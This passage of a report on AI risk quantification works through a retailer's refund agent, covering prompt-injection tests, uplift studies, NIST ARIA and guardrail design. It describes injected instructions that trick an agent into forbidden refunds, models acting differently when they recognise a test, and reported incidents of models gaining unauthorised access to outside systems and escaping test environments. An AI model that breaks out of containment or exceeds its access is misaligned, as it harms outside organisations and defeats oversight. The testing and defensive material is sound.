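6. **Combine the estimates.** A Bayesian network and a Monte Carlo simulation produce a range for annual damage.

The fifth step turns benchmark results into probabilities. The researchers rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five, from easy to hard. For each one, they ask experts to imagine a model that can solve that task more than nine times in ten but usually fails at anything harder. The experts then estimate how likely criminals with full access to that model would be to complete a particular step of the attack. Joining these estimates gives a curve. When a new model comes out, a developer can identify the hardest task it can solve and read the probability off the curve without consulting the experts again.

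The sixth step uses two basic rules. When an attack needs every step to succeed, the probabilities multiply. In the ransomware scenario without AI, the baseline is 70% for gaining higher privileges on a computer, 65% for spreading through the network and 80% for the final encryption. An attacker who had reached the first of these would complete all three with a probability of

0.70 × 0.65 × 0.80 ≈ 36%,

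before counting any other steps. When either of two independent routes would be enough, the probability is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B).

The simulation draws all the values in a run from the same expert. An expert who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the rest, and mixing experts within a run would hide this.

The curve's accuracy depends on the experts' judgements, which the researchers needed because no data connect success on a hacking puzzle to success in a real crime. The researchers also treat some quantities as unrelated even though they know they are related. Their method ignores the likelihood that more criminals would join in as attacks became easier, the same dependence that raised the retailer's loss from $24,000 to $30,000.

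### Results for AI-assisted cyberattacks

The companion paper applies the method to nine scenarios, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. It uses two benchmarks, Cybench (40 tasks from hacking competitions) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 sets of estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five invented experts.

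In seven of the nine scenarios, access to the best AI of October 2025 raised expected damage above the baseline. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs. Estimated damage was much higher still with a future model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. No single quantity explained the increases, so AI seemed to help attackers launch more attacks in some scenarios and better attacks in others.

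Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the method itself caused part of the fall. The language model often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which cut off the rare, expensive outcomes and lowered the average.

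The ransomware scenario is the only one with both human and simulated estimates. For probabilities, the language model's estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they were up to 70% lower. These gaps compounded, so the human and simulated estimates of the increase in total damage could differ more than tenfold. Among the human experts, one gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

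The phishing result deserves particular caution because neither benchmark tests social engineering, the skill of deceiving people, and no human expert group estimated this scenario. AI may well help amateurs write convincing emails, but a score on hacking puzzles is poor evidence of how much it helps.

The models also assume that attackers get past every safeguard on the AI and that defenders don't improve. Both assumptions make the estimates overstate the damage. The models handle rare, extreme losses badly, which probably makes the estimates understate it. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions, although they think the results can help rank risks. The figures also describe AI that is now more than a year old.

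### The dispute over numbers

Critics object first to false precision. Participants at Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that detailed models are worth building when data are sparse, because the output can look accurate while depending heavily on weak assumptions. The retailer's $96,000 has this problem. Reasonable people could put the yearly chance of a campaign at 5% or at 20%, which would make the expected loss from campaigns $48,000 or $192,000.

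A second objection is that base rates are missing. To work out how much damage AI adds, an analyst has to know how much damage criminals would do without it. This will get harder as criminals build AI into their work in ways that nobody records. Even now, databases of security flaws typically don't indicate whether AI played a part in an attack. The retailer's estimate is easier to make because it has records from before it used an agent.

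Most risk models also describe one attack route at one moment, whereas real attackers watch how a system responds and change their approach. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that most security evaluations use a fixed attack, and that defences typically do worse when attackers can test the system and refine their attack first. A success rate measured with last year's attacks is therefore likely to underestimate how often fraudsters succeed now.

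Defenders of quantification reply that qualitative assessments are harder to correct. Almost any outcome fits a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime. But if an assessment predicts ten times the damage and the damage doesn't change, Murray and colleagues argue, somebody has to find out which estimate was wrong. Estimating in numbers also helps people find where they disagree. Two managers who argue over whether the refund agent is "too risky" may find that they disagree only about how long a campaign would run before staff noticed.

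An estimate doesn't have to be exact to be useful. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give very different figures for annual damage, yet the same one of three controls can reduce it most in both. They recommend keeping several models with different assumptions and comparing the results, as climate scientists do.

An organisation can supplement its estimates with fixed rules. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probability estimates with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. The retailer's limits also combine the two, with estimates for fraud losses and an outright ban for payment data. The ban protects customers even if the team's probabilities are badly wrong.

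Explicit numbers are easier to correct, as their defenders say, but only after someone has observed the outcome. Estimates of refund fraud can be checked against losses every month, but a wrong estimate for a catastrophe that has never happened might go uncorrected until it is too late.

### Evidence on accuracy

Jackson and colleagues report that nobody has yet validated a catastrophic AI risk model against outcomes. Developers have no equivalent of the flood records that insurers can use to check a flood model. The available evidence concerns only parts of the modelling process.

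Some well-calibrated generalist forecasters can compete with specialists on certain questions, but it is not yet known whether they can judge how much a particular AI ability helps with one step of a cyberattack. Language models have produced consistent estimates that move in plausible directions, but this doesn't show that the amounts are right. When the SaferAI team compared its simulated experts with two groups of human experts, the simulated experts agreed closely with only one group.

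The team also tested a human reviewer by secretly changing 3 of the 12 probabilities in a scenario, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is some reassurance that review would catch gross errors in the baseline, but the test involved only one person and didn't cover forecasts of AI's effects. A better test, which the researchers hope to run, would be to publish predictions before an uplift study, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without AI.

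The retailer can check one of its own estimates quite soon. If 60 scattered injections succeed each year, it should find about five a month, provided it can detect them. The campaign estimate is much harder to check. Even if the yearly chance really is 10%, the probability of ten years without a campaign is

0.90¹⁰ ≈ 35%,

so a quiet decade would be weak evidence that the estimate was too high.

The team doesn't need a precise figure for its first decision. Scattered injections use up $24,000 of the $40,000 allowance, which leaves $16,000 for campaigns. The $96,000 estimate would have to be at least six times too high for the agent to meet the limit. The estimate also covers only two scenarios, and any fraud the team didn't think of would add to the total. Unless the team finds a very large error, the retailer shouldn't release the agent as designed.

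## Testing the system in realistic scenarios

The retailer's loss estimate for scattered injections relies on a guess that 5% of attempts succeed. The team can replace the guess by attacking a copy of the agent and counting the successes. The count is only useful if the team decides beforehand what each attempt involves, what counts as a success for the attacker and how many successes it would accept.

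### Turning a scenario into a test

A risk scenario describes in general terms how harm could occur, so testing it requires adding enough detail for two people to run the test in the same way.

| Part of the test | Scattered injections |
|---|---|
| Starting state | A copy of the agent with the planned model version and instructions, and invented customers whose orders don't qualify for a refund |
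| Attacker's resources | One account with one past order, ten messages, and no knowledge of the agent's instructions |
| Attack | An instruction in the chat or in a delivery note |
| Failure | The copy of the payment system accepts a refund that the order records don't support |
| Trials | 300, with 30 attempts in each of ten test scenarios |
| Pass mark | At most 7 successful attacks |

The result depends as much on the attacker's resources as on the agent. A tester limited to ten messages will succeed less often than a fraudster who keeps trying all evening, and one who has read the agent's instructions will succeed more often than most fraudsters. The limits in the table suit a test that simulates an opportunist. For an organised group, the team would write a separate test with many accounts and many more attempts.

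The team uses the payment log to identify failures because the agent's messages are unreliable evidence of what it did. The agent might tell a customer that a refund is coming when it hasn't issued one, or that it can't give a refund when its software has already sent the request.

The measured rate becomes more precise with more trials, but the improvement is slow. If the true rate is 5%, about 95% of tests with 300 trials will give a result within 2.5 percentage points of it. Halving that margin takes four times as many trials, or 1,200.

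The pass mark also has to allow for chance. The team wants good evidence that the true rate is below 5%, so it requires the whole 95% interval to be below 5%. This interval is a range from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of tests. With 300 trials, the requirement allows at most 7 successes. A pass mark of 15 successes, which is 5% of 300, would be too lenient because an agent with a true rate of 6% would pass more than a quarter of the time. If the test produces more than 7 successes, the team must recalculate the expected loss using the test result. The team writes this rule down before the first trial.

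### Five ways to run a scenario

| Method | Cost to the retailer | What it can show | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through a scenario | An afternoon of staff time | Gaps in procedures, such as nobody being able to stop the agent at weekends | How the agent behaves |
| Automated test, in which a program sends prepared inputs | Some programming, then very little per trial | A success rate, and any change after a model update | Attacks that nobody prepared |
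| Red teaming | Days or weeks of skilled work | New routes to harm | How often ordinary fraudsters would succeed |
| Simulated environment, with copies of the tools and invented customers | Weeks of engineering, then little per trial | The results of a series of actions, including double refunds | Faults that exist only in the real system |
| Field trial with real customers | Close supervision, and the cost of real mistakes | How people actually use the agent | Rare attacks, unless the trial is very large |

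The tabletop exercise is a sensible first step because it may reveal a fault that the retailer can fix without any testing. The campaign estimate assumes that a group can keep using a working trick for 48 hours. If the exercise shows that the fraud team reads its reports only on Mondays, 48 hours is too short. The team can then run a live drill, in which a colleague starts a fake campaign against the copy and someone times how long the staff take to stop it.

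The other methods work well together. Red teamers could invent the ten test scenarios, and a program could then run the 300 attempts in a simulated environment. The red teamers' own success rate would be a poor substitute for the program's, because skilled people drop an attack that fails and concentrate on one that works.

A field trial would reveal misunderstandings with honest customers that no tester would think of. It would say little about injections. The team expects one attempt in every 2,000 conversations, so a trial of 10,000 conversations would contain about

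10,000 ÷ 2,000 = 5 attempts.

With a success rate of 5%, most such trials would include no successful attack, and the retailer might take this for evidence of safety.

NIST has begun to publish guidance on choosing and designing tests, which version 1.0 of the AI RMF mostly left open. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sought comments until March 2026 on a draft about automated tests of language models and agents. In August NIST released a draft of its TEVV-Athlon Framework (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the framework has four stages and helps organisations build evaluations around their own objectives instead of relying on a standard test. This suits the retailer because no public benchmark covers its refund policy.

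### NIST's ARIA programme

NIST also runs scenario tests of its own in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) describe the pilot in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Five organisations submitted seven AI applications, and NIST tested them in three scenarios:

- **TV Spoilers:** the application discusses a television series without giving away the plot.
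- **Meal Planner:** it suggests food that fits a person's diet and preferences.
- **Pathfinder:** it gives accurate travel information.

These harmless tasks stand in for more serious risks. A plot twist represents private, proprietary or dangerous information. A recipe unsuitable for someone's allergy represents failures of personalisation, such as harmful bias, and an invented landmark represents false claims stated confidently. Stand-ins let ordinary people take part without handling anything dangerous, but they make the results harder to apply to the real risks, because a chatbot that can keep a plot twist secret might still reveal a customer's address.

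NIST tested each scenario at three levels. In model testing, it sent the application a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it for their own purposes, such as planning a trip they might take. Mark Przybocki of NIST said in GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that red teaming can uncover unexpected behaviour, which later evaluations can examine specifically. The red teamers' questionnaire therefore included a question about whether they had produced harmful results outside the scenario.

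In its pilot, NIST (2025) counted a guardrail as broken if an application either released prohibited information or withheld permitted information. This definition is worth copying because an agent that refused every refund would pass the retailer's injection test but be useless. The retailer therefore also needs a matching test with honest customers whose refunds are due.

Annotators then labelled 508 conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the answers into a Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which runs from 0 to 10, with higher scores indicating greater risk. According to NIST's *ARIA Design Document*, the index measures whether an application stays robust and trustworthy in different settings. The pilot report includes three example results, all for the risk that an application is not valid and reliable.

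| Application and scenario | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns that scores for different applications are not comparable, because each application had a different task, but the differences within a row are more informative. For A and B, the fixed prompts gave the lowest risk score of the three levels, so a company that used only automated tests would have thought both applications safer than they seemed when people used them. For C, the fixed prompts gave by far the highest score, perhaps because they were demanding. They asked for hamburgers and hot dogs for someone with coeliac disease, for someone with a nut allergy, and cooked "the more raw, the better".

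In all three examples, the overall score equals the highest of the three levels. This rule is cautious because good results at one level can't offset bad ones at another. It also means that C's overall score depends entirely on eight prompts.

Users of an application can disagree with the people who judge it afterwards. In Pathfinder's field test, the users' answers gave a risk score of 1.67 and the annotators' labels gave 3.06. One possible reason is that travellers can't easily spot false claims about a place they have never visited. The retailer has a similar problem with customer satisfaction scores, because a fraudster who receives a forbidden refund will be satisfied even though the system has failed.

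Annotators also struggled to decide what counted as a failure. When asked whether a guardrail had failed, they chose "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 answers (15%). Among the definite answers, 29% reported a violation, compared with 18% in a calibrated set of 267 answers that NIST also published. (Calibration usually means training annotators until they apply a question in the same way.) Some conversations had several annotators, so neither percentage is a failure rate. The difference between them shows how much a result can depend on the people judging it, which is a strong argument for the retailer's simple test of whether the payment system accepted the refund.

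The pilot showed that NIST could combine three kinds of testing in one score, but it did not show that the score predicts harm. The scores have no margin of error yet, so a reader can't tell whether the difference between 2.88 and 2.36 could be due to chance. NIST plans to add measures of uncertainty and to study whether some indicators should count for more than others. In September 2026, it published a planning manual for people who want to run their own ARIA-style evaluations.

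### Measuring whether AI helps people do harm

Some dangers depend less on what an AI system does than on what a person can do with its help. Uplift studies try to measure this help. In November 2026, NIST opened a draft guide to these studies for public comment, with a deadline of February 22, 2027 (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) note that uplift studies increasingly inform decisions about governing and releasing frontier AI.

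Such a study needs people as well as a model. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign participants by chance to work with or without AI, so that other differences between the groups tend to even out. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, organise their advice around four kinds of validity that social scientists already use:

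- **Statistical conclusion validity:** the data are sufficient to support the conclusion.
- **Internal validity:** access to AI, and nothing else, caused the difference.
- **Construct validity:** the task represents the ability that the researchers want to measure.
- **External validity:** the result would hold for other people, models and places.

Kelly and colleagues add a principle on transparency and repeatability.

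The largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory shows how hard it is to satisfy all of them at once. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that model how someone might build a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

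The researchers took several steps to isolate the effect of AI. They gave everyone four hours of training in using language models before assigning the groups. They blocked AI tools, email and messaging for the 76 people in the internet group. Only four of those people later admitted to occasional AI use. The two groups worked in separate rooms, and couriers mixed their samples so that the assessors couldn't tell which group had produced them. The researchers registered their main measure of success before the study began.

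Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it:

4 ÷ 77 = 5.2% and 5 ÷ 76 = 6.6%.

The difference was not statistically significant, but so few people in either group succeeded that this is only weak evidence that AI made no difference. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting people's chances by about three quarters or multiplying them by about two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculated that, at the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

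Hong and colleagues learned more by recording partial progress. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, and in a combined analysis of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They decided on the combined analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The retailer's team could similarly record how far each injection gets, for example whether the agent requests a forbidden refund that the payment system then rejects. If few attacks succeed completely, these near misses will show which controls are stopping the attacks.

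After the trial's participants had finished, Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for one task to a fifth of its original value because of limits on the materials they had supplied. They reported the change, and they made it before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI, so it couldn't deliberately favour one group. The retailer has no comparison group and can't use the same safeguard, so it should fix its pass mark before testing begins.

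Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The tasks didn't include obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, and the participants were novices who often failed to get good answers from the models. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models are also more than a year old. The trial is good evidence that a model's high benchmark scores don't guarantee that it will make novices competent in a laboratory, but it is poor evidence about what a trained biologist could do with a model from late 2026.

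On a smaller scale, the retailer could have a program randomly assign several hundred scripted refund claims to its agent or its employees, then compare how often each approved forbidden refunds. This would show whether the agent is easier to fool than the employees, which the agent's success rate alone can't show.

### What 300 attempts can show

In the retailer's test, 24 of the 300 injection attempts succeed, well above the pass mark of 7. The measured rate is

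24 ÷ 300 = 8%.

If the trials are independent, the 95% interval runs from 5.4% to 11.6%. The team calculates it with the Wilson formula, which works better for small percentages than simply adding and subtracting a margin:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where p is 0.08, n is 300 and z is 1.96, the standard value for 95%. Even the lower end is above the earlier estimate of 5%, so that guess was probably too low.

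But the 300 trials probably aren't independent, because they are 30 repeats of each of ten scenarios. Repeats provide some information, since a language model can answer the same message differently each time. They mostly show how consistently the agent responds to one kind of attack, and provide little evidence of how it would respond to an eleventh scenario.

Statisticians adjust for this by working out how many independent trials would be equally informative. If each scenario has m attempts and the correlation between attempts in the same scenario is ρ, the number is

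n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With 30 attempts per scenario and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the 300 attempts are worth only

300 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.1) ≈ 77

independent ones. The interval widens to roughly 4% to 16%, which no longer rules out 5%. If every repeat always gave the same result as the first, the team would have just ten independent observations. Adding new scenarios is therefore usually a better use of time than repeating old ones.

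The team should also report the results for each scenario. If the 24 successes are spread evenly, each scenario has two or three and the agent has a general weakness. If they all come from one scenario, that attack works in

24 ÷ 30 = 80%

of attempts. The average is 8% either way, but in the second case anyone who learns the trick will succeed most of the time, and fixing one fault might stop nearly all of the attacks. The average also treats the ten scenarios as equally common, whereas fraudsters will favour whatever works.

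Persistence matters too. If each attempt has an independent 8% chance, someone who makes ten has a

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57%

chance of at least one success. For a campaign, the retailer's safety therefore depends heavily on whether staff notice the failed attempts and block the accounts. The injection test doesn't measure that, though a drill could.

A perfect result needs just as much care. Suppose none of the 300 attacks had succeeded. A true failure rate of 1% would still produce 300 clean trials about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. More generally, with no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about

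3 ÷ n.

The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The approximation is rough for ten independent trials, where the exact bound is 26%. Three hundred clean runs spread across ten scenarios could therefore give a bound anywhere from 1% to 26%, depending on how similar the repeats of each scenario are.

For rare events, the rule requires many trials. If fraudsters tried to obtain other customers' payment data 1,200 times a year, the team would need about 3,600 independent attempts without a leak to show, with 95% confidence, that it should expect less than one leak a year.

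### When the model recognises a test

All of these calculations assume that the agent responds to a test attack as it would to a real one. A language model may notice signs of a test, such as a customer called Test User or an order placed in the year 2099, and respond differently. If it becomes more careful, the measured attack success rate will be too low, and running more trials will make the estimate look more precise without correcting the error.

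The team can reduce the problem by copying the style of real conversations, including spelling mistakes and irrelevant complaints, and by giving the invented customers believable order histories. It can also check for the effect directly by including obvious signs of a test in a random half of the attempts. A clear difference in the success rate between the two halves would show that the signs matter. If there were no difference, the agent might still have responded to something that both halves had in common.

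A model that believes it is being tested can also become less careful. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, observed this in cybersecurity evaluations that required models to break into computer systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. In its September 2026 account, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

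### Keeping the test contained

A flawed test environment can affect outsiders as well as produce misleading results. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had run the models without their usual cyber safeguards, which is standard in this kind of evaluation because safeguards would hide what a model can do. The isolation of the test environment was therefore the main protection for outsiders, and it failed.

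Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic's initial AI-assisted search of 141,000 test transcripts missed a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others. It also gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and employees for an investigation.

Tests can also cause harm without a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses a separate case from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions on live websites and systems. OpenAI had also disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Testers have to plan for mistakes in how the test environment is restricted, for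 actions that the restrictions permit, and for models that try to get around them.

In their October 2026 key practices, NIST, NSA and CISA similarly advise organisations to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit configuration errors and other weaknesses. Before a test, an organisation should give the agent access only to what its task requires, use disposable infrastructure, and tell the agent clearly what is out of bounds. Any necessary network traffic should go through a monitored gateway to a short list of approved destinations. Staff also need a way to stop the agent quickly, and should practise using it.

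The agencies recommend red teaming these controls with both people and AI systems before relying on them. They add that AI should do this testing only where actions outside its task couldn't harm critical systems. Otherwise the test could cause the kind of incident the controls are meant to prevent.

Most of this applies to a refund agent too. The retailer's simulated environment should have its own payment system with no connection to a bank, and login details that work nowhere else. The invented customers need invented email addresses, or the agent could send refund confirmations to real people. Before the first attack, an engineer should try to reach the live payment system from inside the simulated environment and confirm that the attempt fails.

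Containment makes a test less realistic. For example, a copy of the payment system that always responds at once will never produce the delay that causes a double refund. The team can build delays into the copy, which is much safer than connecting the agent to the live system.

The agencies also ask organisations to define a near miss, an event that causes no incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For the retailer, this would include any attempt by the agent to contact a destination outside the approved list, even if the gateway blocks it. When that happens, the team should stop the test, keep the logs, and have someone who did not build the environment check the containment before the attacks resume.

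## Combining the evidence to set guardrails and caps

The retailer's injection test had an 8% success rate, and the upper end of the 95% interval was 11.6%. The team now has a threat model, a rating, a loss estimate and a test result for the same scenario. Before choosing guardrails, it has to put these in one record and resolve any inconsistencies.

Touzet and colleagues found that most published work on advanced AI treats building scenarios and estimating risk as separate tasks. Researchers often quantify what they can already measure, such as a model's benchmark score, even when another step in the scenario matters more.

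### One entry in the risk register

NIST's advice on risk registers comes from its cybersecurity work. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) suggests recording each risk's description, category, priority, likelihood and impact, along with the chosen response, its cost, an owner and the current status. Organisations can add or remove fields.

In October 2026, NIST issued a draft revision of a related guide, SP 800-221, for comment until December 7. It covers AI alongside cybersecurity, privacy and supply chains. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the guide helps organisations express technical risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other business risks. NIST also recognises in the revision that risk can be quantified in several ways. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications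 Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) explains why registers kept at lower levels are useful as input to a profile of the enterprise's main risks. If the retailer records refund fraud in dollars a year, its executives can compare it with losses from shoplifting.

The table shows the entry for scattered injections after the test, with a column for where each item came from.

| Field | Entry | Where it came from |
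|---|---|---|
| Description | Separate fraudsters each put an instruction in a chat or delivery note, and the agent pays one forbidden refund | Threat model |
| Rating | Low, but study further because many small losses could exceed $40,000 a year | Qualitative assessment |
| First estimate | 1,200 attempts × 5% × $400 = $24,000 a year | Quantitative assessment |
| Most important unknown | Success rate: a range of 2% to 10% gives a loss of $9,600 to $48,000 | Quantitative assessment |
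| Test result | 24 successes in 300 attempts; 5.4% to 11.6% if the attempts are independent | Scenario test |
| Target | At most $40,000 a year, together with campaign losses | Risk tolerance |
| Response | Mitigate; cap not yet chosen | Team's decision |
| Owner | Head of the fraud team | Team's decision |

The team used the estimate to decide what to test. It chose the success rate, which was a guess that could change the estimated loss fivefold. If it had started with whatever was easiest to test, it might have measured the agent's politeness instead.

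The register should stay short enough for an executive to read. NIST suggests keeping the assumptions, people involved and detailed plans in a separate "risk detail record" linked to the entry. For this risk, the detail record would hold the ten test scenarios and the reasons for the 5% guess.

NIST also distinguishes the residual risk an organisation wants from the residual risk it has. The retailer's target is fixed at $40,000, while the actual figure changes as it adds guardrails. NIST advises considering both existing and planned controls when estimating likelihood and impact. This could mislead readers if they can't tell which controls already work, so the retailer should give one figure for existing controls and another for planned ones.

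### Updating the success rate

If the team's 5% guess drew on real knowledge of fraud, it is worth combining with the measured 8% through a Bayesian update, which weights each figure by how much evidence it represents. Otherwise, the team could replace the guess with the measured figure.

The team first decides how many trials its guess is worth. It had low confidence in the 5%, so it chooses 20 trials, which is equivalent to having already seen 1 success and 19 failures. Adding the test result gives

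(1 + 24) ÷ (20 + 300) = 25 ÷ 320 ≈ 7.8%.

Mathematically, the team has described its uncertainty with a beta distribution, a curve over the possible success rates. If the curve starts with *a* successes and *b* failures, and the test adds *s* successes in *n* trials, the new average is

(a + s) ÷ (a + b + n).

The test provides 300 of the 320 trials, so it largely determines the estimate. If the team had given its guess the weight of 100 trials, the estimate would have been 7.25%. The team should choose the weight before the test. Otherwise, someone who dislikes the result could pull the estimate back towards 5% by claiming to have been very confident in the guess all along.

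The update also assumes that the 300 attempts are independent. If they give only as much information as 77 independent attempts, as the team calculated for a modest correlation within each scenario, the updated rate is about 7.4%. The best estimate barely changes, but the range around it becomes much wider, which will matter when the retailer chooses a cap.

### When the evidence conflicts

When a rating and a dollar estimate disagree, the team needs to find out why, because averaging them would produce a meaningless number. It should agree on rules for the common kinds of disagreement before it knows which answer those rules will favour.

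| Disagreement | Likely reason | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Low estimate, severe rating | The estimate averages out a rare disaster, or omits harm that has no price | Keep the severe rating and compare the worst case with its own limit or ban |
| High estimate, low rating | The rating describes one event and the estimate describes a year | Use the estimate for any limit in dollars |
| Test result far from the estimate | The guess was wrong, or the test measured a different attack | Check that both describe the same attack, then update the estimate |
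| Good average result, one very successful attack | Fraudsters will copy the attack that works | Fix that attack and test again before using the average |
| Clean test, but a plausible route left out | The testers covered only some of the threat model | Keep the earlier estimate for the untested route |

A low estimate beside a severe rating is the most dangerous disagreement because the number can look like a reason to stop worrying. Suppose the team put the chance of a payment data leak at 1 in 1,000 a year and its cost at $500,000. The expected loss would be

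0.001 × $500,000 = $500 a year,

which is tiny beside the $40,000 limit. But the estimate might omit customers who leave after the leak. NIST warns that leaving out such secondary losses understates a risk and distorts the choice of response. The estimate also says nothing about whether the retailer has the right to expose its customers to the leak.

The retailer has already banned access to other customers' payment data, so that access stays banned even if the $500 estimate is accurate. If a severe risk has no ban or worst-case limit, the team should ask the executive who approves release to set one. The team shouldn't lower the rating to match the estimate.

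The opposite disagreement arose with the two injection scenarios, which were both rated low but together had an expected loss of $120,000 a year. The estimate should prevail here because the limit is in dollars and the low rating for scattered injections came from looking at one refund at a time.

### How guardrails work and how they fail

A guardrail is easier to judge once the team knows which part of the loss it reduces. For example, a filter lowers the fraudster's success rate, while an alarm reduces the number of times a fraudster can repeat a working trick.

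| Guardrail | Use in the refund agent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a function | Staff issue all refunds, and the agent only answers questions | The agent can still reach the function through a setting that someone missed |
| Narrowing permissions | The agent can refund only the logged-in customer's orders, once each | The access rules contain a mistake, or staff widen them later |
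| Cap | The payment system limits each automatic refund | Fraudsters take many refunds just below the cap |
| Filter | Software blocks messages that look like injections | New wording gets through, or the filter blocks honest customers |
| Human approval | An employee decides on refunds above the cap | A busy reviewer approves almost everything |
| Alarm | Unusual refunds alert staff, who stop the agent | Nobody responds, or a slow campaign never triggers it |

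Removing a function gives the strongest protection, provided the function is gone. A configuration error can leave it in place, as happened with internet access in Anthropic's 2026 cybersecurity tests. After removing the agent's permission to issue refunds, the retailer should therefore test the change by trying to make the agent issue one.

Removing the function also removes its benefit, and NIST says organisations should take that loss into account. A narrower permission may keep most of the benefit. If the payment system could check each refund against the whole refund policy using the order records, it could reject a forbidden refund even if a fraudster had fooled the agent. The retailer should build this check if its records are good enough. The calculations below assume it can't yet.

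Caps and permissions have the advantage of working outside the model. Touzet and colleagues point out that firm guarantees about current AI's behaviour are hard to obtain because the systems are opaque, and they call for research into AI systems that developers can verify. The retailer can limit payments without waiting for that research. Ordinary software can reject every automatic refund above $200, and engineers can test that rule much more completely than they can test a language model.

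A filter must recognise an attack to block it. Because attackers can adapt, the filter is likely to perform worse against a persistent fraudster than on a fixed list of attacks.

Filters also make mistakes about honest customers, who far outnumber fraudsters. Suppose a filter caught all 1,200 injection attempts a year but wrongly blocked 1% of other conversations. It would block about 24,000 honest conversations, so

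24,000 ÷ (24,000 + 1,200) ≈ 95%

of the conversations it blocked would be honest. The retailer could send them to staff instead of ending them, but it would have to pay for the extra work. When it tests the filter, it should count both missed attacks and wrongly blocked customers as failures, much as NIST did in its ARIA pilot.

If the person approving refunds sees only the agent's summary, an injection that fools the agent may produce a summary that fools the reviewer too, so the reviewer needs the original order records. The retailer can test reviewers by adding a few invented fraudulent refunds to their queue and counting how many they approve.

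Alarms also need testing because they can miss incidents, as Anthropic's first search of its test transcripts did. The key practices from NIST, NSA and CISA treat validating and securing monitors as a separate task from monitoring. For the retailer, this means checking that the alarm detects an invented campaign and making sure the agent can't change the payment log the alarm relies on.

Several guardrails together give less protection than their separate results suggest if they share a weakness. A filter that misses 10% of attacks and a reviewer who misses 10% would together miss

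10% × 10% = 1%

if their mistakes were independent. If the attacks that pass the filter are also the most convincing ones, the combined figure could be close to 10%. The team should test the guardrails together and record which one stopped each attack.

NIST is developing more specific help with choosing controls. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned series of "control overlays" that will help organisations adapt and prioritise security controls for AI systems, but the retailer will still have to work out its own numbers.

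### Choosing the refund cap

The retailer plans to add an alarm that ends a campaign after 12 hours instead of 48. This would cut the loss from one campaign from $960,000 to

50 refunds an hour × 12 hours × $400 = $240,000.

The improvement is large, but $240,000 is still above the $200,000 campaign limit. A filter alone wouldn't solve this. It could make a successful campaign less likely, but once a fraudster found wording that worked, each refund would cost as much as before.

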